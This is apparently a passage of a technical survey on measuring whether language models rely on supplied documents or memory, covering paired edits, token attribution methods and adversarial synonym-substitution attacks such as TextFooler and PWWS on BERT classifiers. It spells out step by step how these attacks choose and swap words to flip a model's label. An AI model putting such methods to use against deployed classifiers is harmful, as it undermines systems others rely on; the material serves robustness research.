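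In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer passages and found more resistance to the context. They first established which of two competing answers a model would give from memory, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 still sometimes used memory, and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with agreement. When told to answer only from memory, it still sometimes used the passage. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage to 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradiction, but was 71.8 per cent with an implausible one.

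Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked one answer wrong even though it matched the passage, because the passage recommended absurd treatments for toothache. In a paired test, such a judge might reject "Ballarat" even though the altered passage supports it. Comparing the answer with the expected word avoids this problem.

Plausibility affects the paired test as well. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6 per cent of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3 per cent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The model's use of the unedited passages can't have changed, so the extra cases must reflect how it treated the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B produced an answer containing the false value, the remembered value and a statement that the source seemed wrong. A model that produces such an answer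 has processed the passage, so it would be a mistake to group it with Model A.

### Replacing everything the model might remember

Another way to deal with the memory problem is to change the facts in the text so that remembering the original doesn't help. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They wrote rules to keep each text consistent, so that events stayed in order and subtotals added up to the total. Each article had 12 questions and ten invented versions.

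All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question needed reasoning and its answer changed with the names and numbers. The drop averaged 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points over the types of reasoning question, and the largest drop on any one type was 15.7 points. Only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong answers to these questions matched the answer for the real article, so the models seem rarely to have been reciting the real facts. Familiar names seem to help a model work with a text even when it doesn't recall the answer, though the study doesn't establish how.

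A model may take the relevant facts from the passage and still depend on memory to handle them, which complicates the division between memory and context. If Model B correctly answered a question about an invented country called Veltria, that would show it can use such a passage, but not that it used the one about Australia.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. They suggest that a half-altered text conflicts with the model's prior knowledge about the real names that remain. A single meaning-changing edit in a well-known article creates a similar conflict, so some of the resulting errors may come from that conflict rather than from a failure to use the text.

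Some evidence from inside models suggests that using a context and recalling a fact are at least partly separate processes. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, scrambled a small component of the numbers a model computes as it reads. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the preference for the passage's answer over the remembered one from 88 to 22 per cent on one dataset. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions without a passage fell by no more than two percentage points. The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

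### Cases that strain the table

A text may state the same fact twice. Suppose the passage about Canberra has the title "Canberra, capital of Australia". If the tester replaces "Canberra" with "Ballarat" only in the body, a model that uses the whole text may still answer "Canberra", and the result falls in the second row as if the model had ignored the text. Abbas and colleagues made this mistake at first by editing the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the share of claims that appeared to come from memory.

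The remedy is to change every statement of the fact together. Changing them one at a time is still informative, but an unchanged answer then shows only that the remaining statements were enough to produce it. The number of statements may also matter. When Sun and colleagues repeated the same evidence several times, the models made fewer errors overall, and when they did err, they tended to choose whichever answer appeared more often. Changing one mention out of three may therefore leave the answer the same even if the model uses all three.

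Questions about the wording itself reverse the expected result of the synonym edit. If the user asks how many letters are in the word after "is" in the notice, the answer should change from four to six when "shut" becomes "closed". If the user asks for a quotation, the new word should appear in it. A model that handles the text properly therefore falls in the third row. Translation is less clear-cut, because "shut" and "closed" would both normally become "fermé" in French, but other pairs of synonyms have different best translations.

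Copying is also less affected by conflicts between the model's memory and the context. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, contradicting the model's beliefs made little difference when the task was to extract a sentence from the passage. Famous texts might be an exception, since a model could recite them from memory. To test for this, a tester can replace one word of a well-known poem with a synonym and ask for the line as given. A model that supplies the original word has probably recited the line.

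The table also allows only two results for each edit, stable or changed. Suppose "closed" lowers the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.6, a divergence of 0.226, as in the earlier example. If "open" lowers it to 0.05, the divergence is about 2.38, roughly ten times as large. The model then depends somewhat on the word and much more on the meaning. If "open" had instead lowered the probability only to 0.58, the two edits would have had nearly the same effect, and the reasonable conclusion would be that the model responds to a disturbance at that position and not to the meaning of the notice. It therefore helps to report the size of both effects before sorting them into rows.

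### Estimating the two effects over many questions

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned a similar pair of edits into an overall score in *Beyond Surface Structure*. They call a question's core meaning its deep structure and its form of expression its surface structure. Ideally they would measure the direct causal effect of deep structure on the answer by changing the meaning while holding the form fixed.

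Han and colleagues can't isolate the effect of meaning exactly. Masking the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both the question's meaning and its form. To isolate the effect of meaning, they would have to subtract the effect of the new form alone, which requires a question that reads "What is [mask] times 20?" but still asks for 50 times 20. No such question exists, so as a close substitute they mask a nearby unimportant word and leave the 50 visible.

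For each question that a model initially answered correctly, they make both edits and record whether the answer changes. Let $P_1$ be the share of answers that change after the edit to meaning, and $P_0$ the share that change after the edit to form alone. Then

$$\text{AICE} = P_0, \qquad \text{ADCE} = P_1 - P_0.$$

AICE, the approximated indirect causal effect, estimates the influence of surface structure. ADCE, the approximated direct causal effect, estimates the influence of deep structure and ranges from −1 to 1. If 90 per cent of answers change when the meaning changes and 20 per cent change when only the form changes, ADCE is 0.7.

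ADCE is the share of questions in the first row of the four outcomes minus the share in the fourth, because the other two rows cancel out. A model that never changes its answer would look perfect under a synonym test alone but scores zero on ADCE, which answers the memory objection. A model that changes its answer after every edit also scores zero. The two rates distinguish these models, so a tester should report both rates as well as their difference.

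Han and colleagues also relate ADCE to necessity and sufficiency. The relation assumes that any answer that changes with the form alone would also change with the meaning, so the fourth row is empty. Necessity is then the share of answers changed by the edit to meaning that needed the change of meaning, which is $(P_1 - P_0)/P_1$, or 0.78 in the example. Sufficiency is the share of answers unchanged by the edit to form that a change of meaning would be enough to alter, which is $(P_1 - P_0)/(1 - P_0)$, or 0.875. Multiplying necessity by $P_1$ or sufficiency by $1 - P_0$ gives ADCE, so ADCE is also the average of the two products. The paper swaps the two weights, which would give 0.705 instead of 0.7. Correcting this doesn't affect the scores, which are calculated directly from the two rates.

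The researchers scored 12 models on five benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic and common sense. Where no single word carried the meaning, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the question and then check the result by answering it again. Most models had a positive ADCE, and more accurate models tended to have a higher one. The GPT and Claude models depended more on deep structure, while the open models were more sensitive to surface structure, though larger ones were less so. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is of limited use now.

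Han and colleagues also trained Llama-3 models to recognise toxic comments, using data in which mentions of a group's identity increasingly went together with the toxic label. As this association grew stronger, accuracy on comments that fitted the pattern stayed high, but ADCE fell. The high accuracy hid the models' reliance on the identity mentions.

The benchmarks had no retrieved documents, and the edits were to the questions. Hiding an unimportant word also differs from replacing an influential one with a synonym. These scores show that paired edits can separate sensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to form, but they don't measure how much any model relied on a supplied text. To measure that, a tester would keep the question fixed and make both edits in the document.

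## How the influence of a token is measured

A tester who edits a document of several thousand words this way has to decide which words to replace. Most methods of ranking words by influence come from work on classifiers, which give a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. These methods apply directly to the museum question because it has only two answers, but a tester has to make a few more decisions to use them on longer answers.

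### Deletion and the unknown-word token

The simplest method is to delete a word and run the model again. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used it to choose targets for their attack, TextFooler. Write $y$ for the model's original answer, $q$ for the question, $c$ for the context and $c_{\setminus i}$ for the context without word $i$. The score is

$$I_i = p(y \mid q, c) - p(y \mid q, c_{\setminus i}).$$

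Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 with the full museum notice. The table shows invented results for deleting each word of the first sentence.

| Deleted word | What remains | Probability of "no" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | museum is shut on Tuesdays | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| museum | The is shut on Tuesdays | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| is | The museum shut on Tuesdays | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| shut | The museum is on Tuesdays | 0.35 | 0.55 |
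| on | The museum is shut Tuesdays | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Tuesdays | The museum is shut on | 0.70 | 0.20 |

"Shut" comes first and "Tuesdays" second. When a deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the new label's probability. Deleting "shut" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.10 to 0.65, so the word's score becomes 1.10. With two labels, this addition can't change the order, because a word that flips the label already has a larger drop than any word that doesn't. It can change the order when there are three or more labels.

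Jin and colleagues then drop stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", to avoid damaging the grammar. Their examples of stop words include "none", which can easily determine a model's answer. Skipping it matters little in a synonym test, since "none" has no convenient synonym, but someone using the list of influential words to explain an answer would overlook its effect.

Ranking $n$ words takes $n + 1$ queries (runs of the model), one for the full text and one for each deletion, so the 13-word museum notice takes 14. A whole attack takes more queries because it also tests replacements. Against BERT, a language model from 2018, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words.

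Deletion also moves everything after the missing word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, instead replace the word with a token that stands for an unknown word:

$$S_i = p(y \mid q, c) - p(y \mid q, \hat{c}_i),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the context with word $i$ set to unknown. The cost is the same, and the text keeps its length. But the method works best if the model has learned to treat the token as a gap. Models that build rare words out of smaller pieces have little need for an unknown-word token, so a tester may have to use some other placeholder, which could itself affect the answer.

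### Gradients and attention weights

A tester with access to the model's internals can avoid a separate run for every word by using gradients, as attacks on images do. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, include a ranking by the size, or norm, of the gradient for each word's embedding:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $L$ is the loss, the measure of the model's error. One pass forward through the model and one pass back give the gradients for all the words at once.

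The gradient's norm is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it. It also measures the effect of a tiny movement of the embedding, whereas replacing "shut" with "closed" is a jump to a different point. Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input, moves towards the real one in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Multiplying the average by the total change in the embedding gives each word a signed score. In theory, the scores add up to the difference in output between the blank input and the real text. Each step requires another gradient, so using more steps takes more computation.

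The sum of the scores can differ greatly from the change in output it should equal. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The median discrepancy was 56 per cent of the change in output with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Much of it arose because the model switched sub-networks between steps. When the choice of sub-networks was held fixed, the discrepancy at 200 steps was 17 per cent. Even without this correction, the scores ranked tokens better than chance for most outputs, so the ranking can be useful even when the sum is wrong.

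Attention weights also come from inside the model. When a language model processes a token, components called attention heads combine information from other tokens, giving token $i$ the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is a relevance score that the head computes. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a single run yields all of them. But a model has many heads in many layers, so the tester has to combine their weights. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, averaged over all of them. The resulting scores came close to those of their own method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a weight shows how much of a token's information a head passes on, not how the later layers use it.

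### Combining salience with the effect of a synonym

A word may be highly salient and still have no synonym that affects the answer. Ren and colleagues designed probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS) to take both into account. It has four steps:

1. Compute each word's salience $S_i$ with the unknown-word token.
2. Look up the word's synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and try each one. Record the largest fall in the answer's probability, $\Delta P_i^*$.
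3. Convert the saliences into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiply each weight by the corresponding fall:

$$H_i = \frac{\exp(S_i)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)} \, \Delta P_i^*.$$

4. Starting with the highest $H_i$, replace words with the synonyms from step 2 until the label changes.

Suppose the unknown-word token gives the same saliences as deletion did in the table, 0.55 for "shut" and 0.06 for "museum". Replacing "shut" with "closed" lowers the probability of "no" by 0.02, and replacing "museum" with "gallery" lowers it by 0.08. The weight for "shut" is $e^{0.55 - 0.06} \approx 1.63$ times the weight for "museum", but "gallery" has four times the effect of "closed". "Museum" therefore ranks first despite its lower salience, with a score about two and a half times as high.

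The formula makes results like this likely. A salience is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and no weight can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another. The effects of synonyms can differ by much larger factors. This helps an attacker, because the ranking favours replacements that work. It is a problem for a tester, because the ranking already includes the results of trying the synonyms and gives priority to words whose synonyms are inexact, such as "gallery" for "museum".

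| Method | Runs needed to rank $n$ words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $n + 1$ | Output probabilities |
| Unknown-word token | $n + 1$ | Output probabilities |
| Gradient norm | One forward and one backward pass | Model internals |
| Attention weights | One forward pass | Model internals |
| PWWS | $n + 1$, plus one for each candidate synonym | Output probabilities |

Yoo and colleagues counted the queries used in whole attacks, including the search for replacements. In attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews and synonyms from WordNet, an attack took an average of 94 queries when it measured influence with gradients, 232 with the unknown-word token, 238 with deletion and 395 with PWWS. With replacements from HowNet, another lexical database, deletion took 364 queries and PWWS took 1,300.

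Computing gradients on large models requires a lot of memory. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, therefore trained small Polish classifiers, ranked words by their influence on these classifiers, and edited the same words in texts given to larger models. However, the ranking describes the small classifiers, and the larger models may rely on different words.

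### When the answer is a long text

Before deleting anything, the tester has to decide which probability to compare. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability of the original response, as in the simpler version of Jung's measure. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average log-probability of the response's tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking for a single response, but it makes scores easier to compare between short and long responses.

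If the tester scores the whole reply, "pupils" in the notice will probably rank high, because the model would hardly have produced the second half without it. To learn why the model answered "no", the tester should score only the first word. More generally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a selected statement, consisting of response tokens $r_i$ to $r_j$, by

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid c, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

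The tokens before the statement stay fixed, which can hide some of the context's influence. After "No, the museum is", the next word is easy to guess, so deleting "shut" from the notice may barely lower the probability of "shut" in the reply, even though the notice caused the model to begin with "No". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes methods that only add up the prompt's direct influence on each output token for this reason. Its method builds a graph that also includes the influence of earlier output tokens on later ones, then combines the influence along the paths back to the prompt.

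On 120 short factual questions, Nguyen found that integrated gradients assigned 29 per cent of the total score to the answer's own earlier tokens, 25 per cent to the question, and most of the rest to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as evidence that the prompt mattered little. Holding the earlier output fixed and scoring only the prompt changed how the prompt's tokens ranked, and the two lists of the top five overlapped by 56 per cent on average. These prompts contained no retrieved document, which would have taken some share of the score.

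The rankings also depended on whether Nguyen scored the output token by its probability or its log-probability. The top-five lists from the two measures overlapped by 43 per cent. Deletion would give the same ranking with either measure, because a larger fall in one always means a larger fall in the other. Integrated gradients can give different rankings because it adds up slopes along a path, and the slopes of the two measures differ at each point.

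When a word has several tokens, the tester also has to combine their scores. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the mean. If a model split "Tuesdays" into two pieces with scores of 0.18 and 0.02, the mean would be 0.10 and the sum 0.20. A one-token word scoring 0.15 would then rank above "Tuesdays" if the tester used the mean, but below it if the tester used the sum. Deletion avoids this choice because the tester can remove all the pieces together.

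When an output word is split into several tokens, *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, because multiplying them makes longer words look improbable. If the two tokens of "bakery" have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, their product is 0.49 and their geometric mean is 0.70. The product is the actual probability of producing the word as those two tokens, but the geometric mean is useful for comparing words of different lengths.

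### Scoring sentences before words

Methods for attributing an answer to a long context often score sentences rather than single tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that changing single tokens corrupts the syntax and produces inputs unlike normal text, which makes the scores noisy. Scoring sentences also reduces the number of combinations, since many methods remove several units at once to see how they work together, and $n$ units have $2^n$ subsets. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* treats sentences as a compromise, because paragraphs may be too coarse to show which part mattered.

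ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, became a common point of comparison. It repeatedly removes a random selection of sentences from the context and computes the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logarithmic scale) from which sentences were present. The fitting favours giving most sentences a weight of zero, and each sentence's weight is its score. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough because the response depended mainly on two sentences.

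A tester could then delete single words from the top-ranked sentence only. If those 98 sentences averaged 20 words each, this would take 53 queries, compared with 1,961 for deleting every word in the document separately. The shortcut would miss influential words in lower-ranked sentences.

*TokenShapley* (2025) aims to measure each individual token's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the token's contribution over all subsets of the other tokens. Computing this value by trying every subset is impractical, because even a 30-word notice has over 500 million subsets for each word.

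Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite, TokenShapley and two other recent methods on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection the researchers later trained the models on and three from a collection they left out of that training. They reasoned that a passage supports the answer whether or not a model has learned its contents, so a good method should rank the passages the same way before and after training.

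On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model and method. Under the formula Trinh and colleagues used, two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest results were barely above chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise rather than an effect of the training. But the three methods based on the response's probability also gave lower scores after training, which would be expected if the models relied less on the passages. Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training collection, but the best result was 52 per cent correct, against 50 per cent for guessing.

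The falling scores are a flaw in a measure of whether a passage supports the answer, though they may accurately reflect how much the answer depends on the passage being there. A tester who sees only a low score can't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or was relevant but not needed to produce the answer.

### Influence without dependence on meaning

A high deletion score shows that removing a word affects the output, but not that the effect came from losing the word's meaning. Deleting "shut" leaves "The museum is on Tuesdays", which sounds like a notice about an event, and part of the fall in the probability of "no" may come from the odd wording. Jin and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for producing unnatural text by erasing single words, yet they also erase single words when ranking words.

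A low score can be misleading too. Suppose the notice also has the heading "Closed Tuesdays", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 with one or both statements and 0.40 with neither. Deleting only "shut" or only "closed" changes nothing because the other word remains, so both score zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them (the overdetermination described earlier). Averaging over subsets corrects this. Each word adds 0.50 when the other is absent and nothing when it is present, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

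The results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that such redundancy is common in contexts with several relevant passages. With the model Qwen3-32B, the passage that the method TracLLM ranked first alone recovered 86 per cent of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage lost only 25 per cent of the gain, presumably because the other passages supplied much of the same information. Averaging over subsets can't correct for redundancy between a passage and the model's memory.

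A high score may also belong to a spurious cue, a word that influences the answer without supporting it, as "admission" did in the earlier example. Replacing "admission" with "entry" could expose the problem, but not if the model associates the whole subject of entry fees with "no", because the synonym doesn't change the subject.

### When synonyms change the ranking

Synonym substitution can also change which words appear influential. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for substitutions that kept a classifier's label the same but changed the scores for each word's influence as much as possible. They tested gradient scores, integrated gradients and attention weights on six kinds of model and five text datasets. Their program tried up to 15 synonyms for a word, rejected those with a different part of speech, and chose the one that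 changed the scores most. It replaced at most 40 per cent of a text's words.

In one news item, about a proposed American base in Romania, the classifier gave the label "World" a probability of 0.99 before the edits and 0.97 after. The correlation between the word scores before and after the edits was −0.07, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relation. In a film review it was 0.18. These figures are illustrative examples, not averages, but the paper's search lowered the correlation substantially across all the collections and models. Attention weights in transformers, the type of model behind current language models, seemed more robust than the other explanations.

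Many of the replacements were poor synonyms. In the news item, "rumsfeld" became "clinton", which changes who the story is about. In the review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". The most frequent replacements included "tar" for "oil" and "whopping" for "great". The study therefore shows how far explanations can shift under edits that a program classifies as synonyms. The shift could be much smaller with synonyms that match the original word's sense, particularly if they aren't chosen for being the most disruptive.

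Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful, because similar texts with the same label received very different ones. That conclusion assumes the classifier reached both labels in the same way. A changed ranking alone doesn't show that the explanations are unfaithful, because the classifier may have relied on different words in the two versions, in which case both explanations could be correct.

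In the synonym test, a ranking made from the original text may be out of date after the first replacement. The tester can reconsider all the remaining words after each replacement, but this takes many more queries. In the WordNet attacks on Yelp reviews, a search that did so averaged 1,480 queries, compared with 238 for the one that ranked words once by deletion. The starting wording may matter as well. If the museum notice had originally said "closed", "Tuesdays" might have ranked first, and the tester would have edited a different word. Ranking the words in several acceptable versions of the text would show whether the ranking depends on the starting wording.

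An unstable ranking is less of a problem for the test than for an explanation of the model's output, because the test uses the ranking only to choose which words to replace. If replacing "shut" with "closed" changes the answer, the change is real regardless of how "shut" ranked. An unchanged answer is harder to trust, since a bad ranking may have led the tester to replace words that had no influence. It would help to report the effect of deleting each replaced word, because an answer that stays the same with "closed" is more informative if deleting "shut" would have changed it.

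## Whether targeting influential words beats random edits

Researchers who attack classifiers have tested whether replacing words in order of influence works better than replacing them at random. The advantage ranged from more than 50 percentage points to almost nothing, largely because the studies set different rules for their random edits.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is the standard example of a targeted search. It ranks the words by deletion, removes the stop words, and then works down the list:

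1. For the next word, it collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, which are the words with the closest embeddings, and discards any with a different part of speech.
2. It puts each candidate into the text and discards those that change the text too much, according to a program that scores the similarity of sentences.
3. It runs the model on each remaining version. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops.
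4. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most, and moves on to the next word.

Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 with the museum notice (all figures in this example are invented). "Shut" ranks as the most influential word. Replacing it with "closed" lowers the probability to 0.88, and replacing it with "locked" lowers it to 0.55, so the search keeps "locked". "Tuesdays" has no synonym, so the search moves on to "museum", and replacing that with "gallery" lowers the probability to 0.47. The answer is now "yes", and the search stops at "The gallery is locked on Tuesdays".

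In the original experiments, BERT classified 90.9 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly before the attack and 13.6 per cent after it. The attack therefore succeeded on about 85 per cent of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler changed 6.1 per cent of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length. Of the five classification tasks, BERT remained most accurate on fake news detection, where its accuracy fell from 97.8 to 19.3 per cent. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler easily made real articles look fake but had trouble making fake articles look real. BERT is an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, though later studies reused TextFooler's search method.

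Jin and colleagues tested how much ranking words by influence contributed to the attack by choosing words at random instead, keeping the rest of the search and the share of words changed the same. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent with ranking, but only to 68.3 per cent with random words. The gap was about as large on two other tasks. On news topics, accuracy after the attack was 12.5 per cent with ranking and 80.8 per cent with random words. On sentence pairs, it was 4.0 and 59.2 per cent.

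### Random order with the same substitutes

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods with the same candidate substitutes and restrictions. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One search went through the words in random order. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

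| Texts | Substitutes | Unknown-word ranking | PWWS | Gradient ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | HowNet | 92.3 | 95.1 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
| Yelp | WordNet | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Film reviews | HowNet | 53.6 | 73.6 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| Film reviews | WordNet | 55.6 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| SNLI | HowNet | 85.1 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 82.6 |
| SNLI | WordNet | 47.3 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 46.2 |

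On Yelp reviews with HowNet, unknown-word ranking had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than random order. With WordNet, the gap was 1.4 points, or about 14 of the 1,000 reviews. On SNLI with HowNet, gradient ranking had a success rate 14 points lower than random order.

Yoo and colleagues also used a third source of substitutes and a second model, an older type of network called an LSTM, for a total of 15 combinations. Unknown-word ranking beat random order in every combination, but by a median of only 1.9 points. The advantage exceeded 5 points in three combinations, all using HowNet.

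### Why the gap can be small

The random version in this study is still a strong attack because only the order in which it visits the words is random. At each position it tries every permitted substitute and keeps the most damaging one, and it stops when the label changes or it has gone through all the words.

Suppose five words in the museum notice have usable synonyms, and the answer changes only when the tester replaces "shut". A good ranking puts "shut" first, while a random order reaches it third on average. If the tester may go through all five words, both searches always succeed. If the tester may change only one word, the ranked search still always succeeds, but the random one succeeds one time in five. The ranking therefore raises the success rate by 80 percentage points when only one word may be changed, but doesn't raise it when all five may be tried.

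Jin and colleagues limited their random version to the share of words that the ranked search had changed, so it would often have reached that limit before changing a word that mattered. The random version that Yoo and colleagues tested did not have this limit.

Even when a search can try replacing every word, the order can affect the outcome because the altered text has to stay similar to the original. Yoo and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 on an automatic similarity scale. An early replacement that does nothing to change the label can use up some of the permitted change and leave less for later replacements. A bad ranking may do harm this way, though the study doesn't test it. It also doesn't explain why ranking helped much more with HowNet than with WordNet.

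For a retrieved document, the comparison with a fixed number of edits is more relevant, because a tester is unlikely to replace every word. If 2,000 words have synonyms and five of them could change the answer, ten random edits have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of the five. Ranking words by influence should therefore matter more in a long document than in a short review, provided the ranking puts those five words near the top.

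### Queries and words changed

A success rate also doesn't show how many queries each search needs. On Yelp reviews with WordNet, a successful attack took an average of 118 queries in random order and 232 with unknown-word ranking. Ranking uses queries before any word is replaced, so random order did better when Yoo and colleagues allowed very few queries, but unknown-word ranking and deletion did better with any larger limit.

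The ranked search also changed fewer words than the random-order search. On the reviews that every search attacked successfully, it replaced 9.0 per cent of the words when using WordNet substitutes, compared with 11.2 per cent for random order. With HowNet, the figures were 4.7 and 7.5 per cent. The ranked search's texts also read more naturally, at least by an automatic measure, perplexity, which rose by 42 per cent with HowNet, compared with 75 per cent for random order.

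Needing fewer edits may be a better reason for a tester to rank words than the success rate. Any replacement could be a bad synonym, so an answer that changes after two replacements is easier to interpret than one that changes after ten. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, a different team from TextFooler's, also report in *Adversarial Named Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement* that edits guided by word scores reached comparable success rates with fewer modifications.

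### Two results from entity recognition

Entity recognition means finding names in a text and labelling them as people, places, organisations and so on. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, adapted TextFooler to this task by replacing words around a name until BERT mislabelled it. When the attack ranked words by influence, it fully succeeded on 37.3 per cent of the names that BERT had originally labelled correctly, compared with 9.5 per cent without ranking. Dirkson and colleagues conclude that the ranking is crucial.

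However, the version without ranking also changed half as many words, 6.9 per cent against 13.8. According to the paper, this suggests that attacks without ranking needed fewer changes. But when Yoo and colleagues let a random search continue through the whole text, it changed more words than the ranked one. The unranked attack on names may have stopped earlier, or it may have succeeded only on names that were easy to attack. The paper doesn't explain how this version chose words or when it stopped, so the ranking may not account for the whole gap. The success rate also varied more between runs without ranking, by 4.3 points instead of 0.5.

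In this task, a single replacement was enough in over 75 per cent of cases, and most successful replacements were within one or two words of the name. A random edit elsewhere in the sentence would therefore usually fail.

Even so, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, found no clear advantage for ranking words by influence on the same task. They changed equal numbers of words under each method and picked WordNet synonyms at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones. Replacing five words per sentence lowered BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct, by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Gradient ranking and random selection did more damage than the three methods that chose words by grammatical role, though random selection left the text less similar to the original.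 The gradients apparently came from BERT before it was trained on the task, so the ranking may have been a poor guide to which words influenced the attacked model.

The designs differ enough that the sizes of the gaps are not comparable.

| Study | Synonym in the random version | Words it changed | Advantage of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Most damaging | Same share as with ranking | 55 to 68 points of accuracy |
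| Yoo and colleagues | Most damaging | As many as needed | 0.2 to 20 points of success, for unknown-word ranking |
| Dirkson and colleagues | Probably the most damaging | Half as many as with ranking | 28 points of success |
| Chen and colleagues | Random | Same number as with ranking | No clear advantage |

A cleaner experiment would replace either the most influential words or random ones, with either the most damaging synonyms or random ones, and test all four combinations on the same texts with the same number of edits. The results would show how much of an attack's success comes from the choice of word and how much from the choice of synonym.

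### How words that carry no information can change a label

The choice of replacement could matter a great deal even where the original word has no influence. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) give a statistical argument for this in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. In their example, "definitely" occurs by chance more often in the positive reviews of a training set than in the negative ones, so a classifier trained on those reviews learns to treat it as a sign of a positive review. If "certainly" has no such association, replacing it with "definitely" pushes the classifier towards "positive" without changing the meaning.

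Take a word that is truly equally common in both classes, and write $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the number of times one would expect it in the positive and negative training reviews. The logarithm of the ratio between its two observed frequencies varies around zero by chance. It roughly follows a normal distribution with variance

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}.$$

Kuleshov and colleagues call a word spurious if this log-ratio exceeds some threshold $\gamma$. Among $V$ such words, the expected number of spurious ones is

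$$V\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. (The paper uses a smaller variance, which makes its version a lower bound.)

If a word is expected to appear 50 times in each class, $\sigma$ is 0.2. With $\gamma$ set at 0.4, a word passes the threshold if it appears at least about one and a half times as often in positive reviews. About 2.3 per cent of words, or 230 out of 10,000, will pass by chance. For words expected 10 times in each class, the number rises to more than 1,800 out of 10,000.

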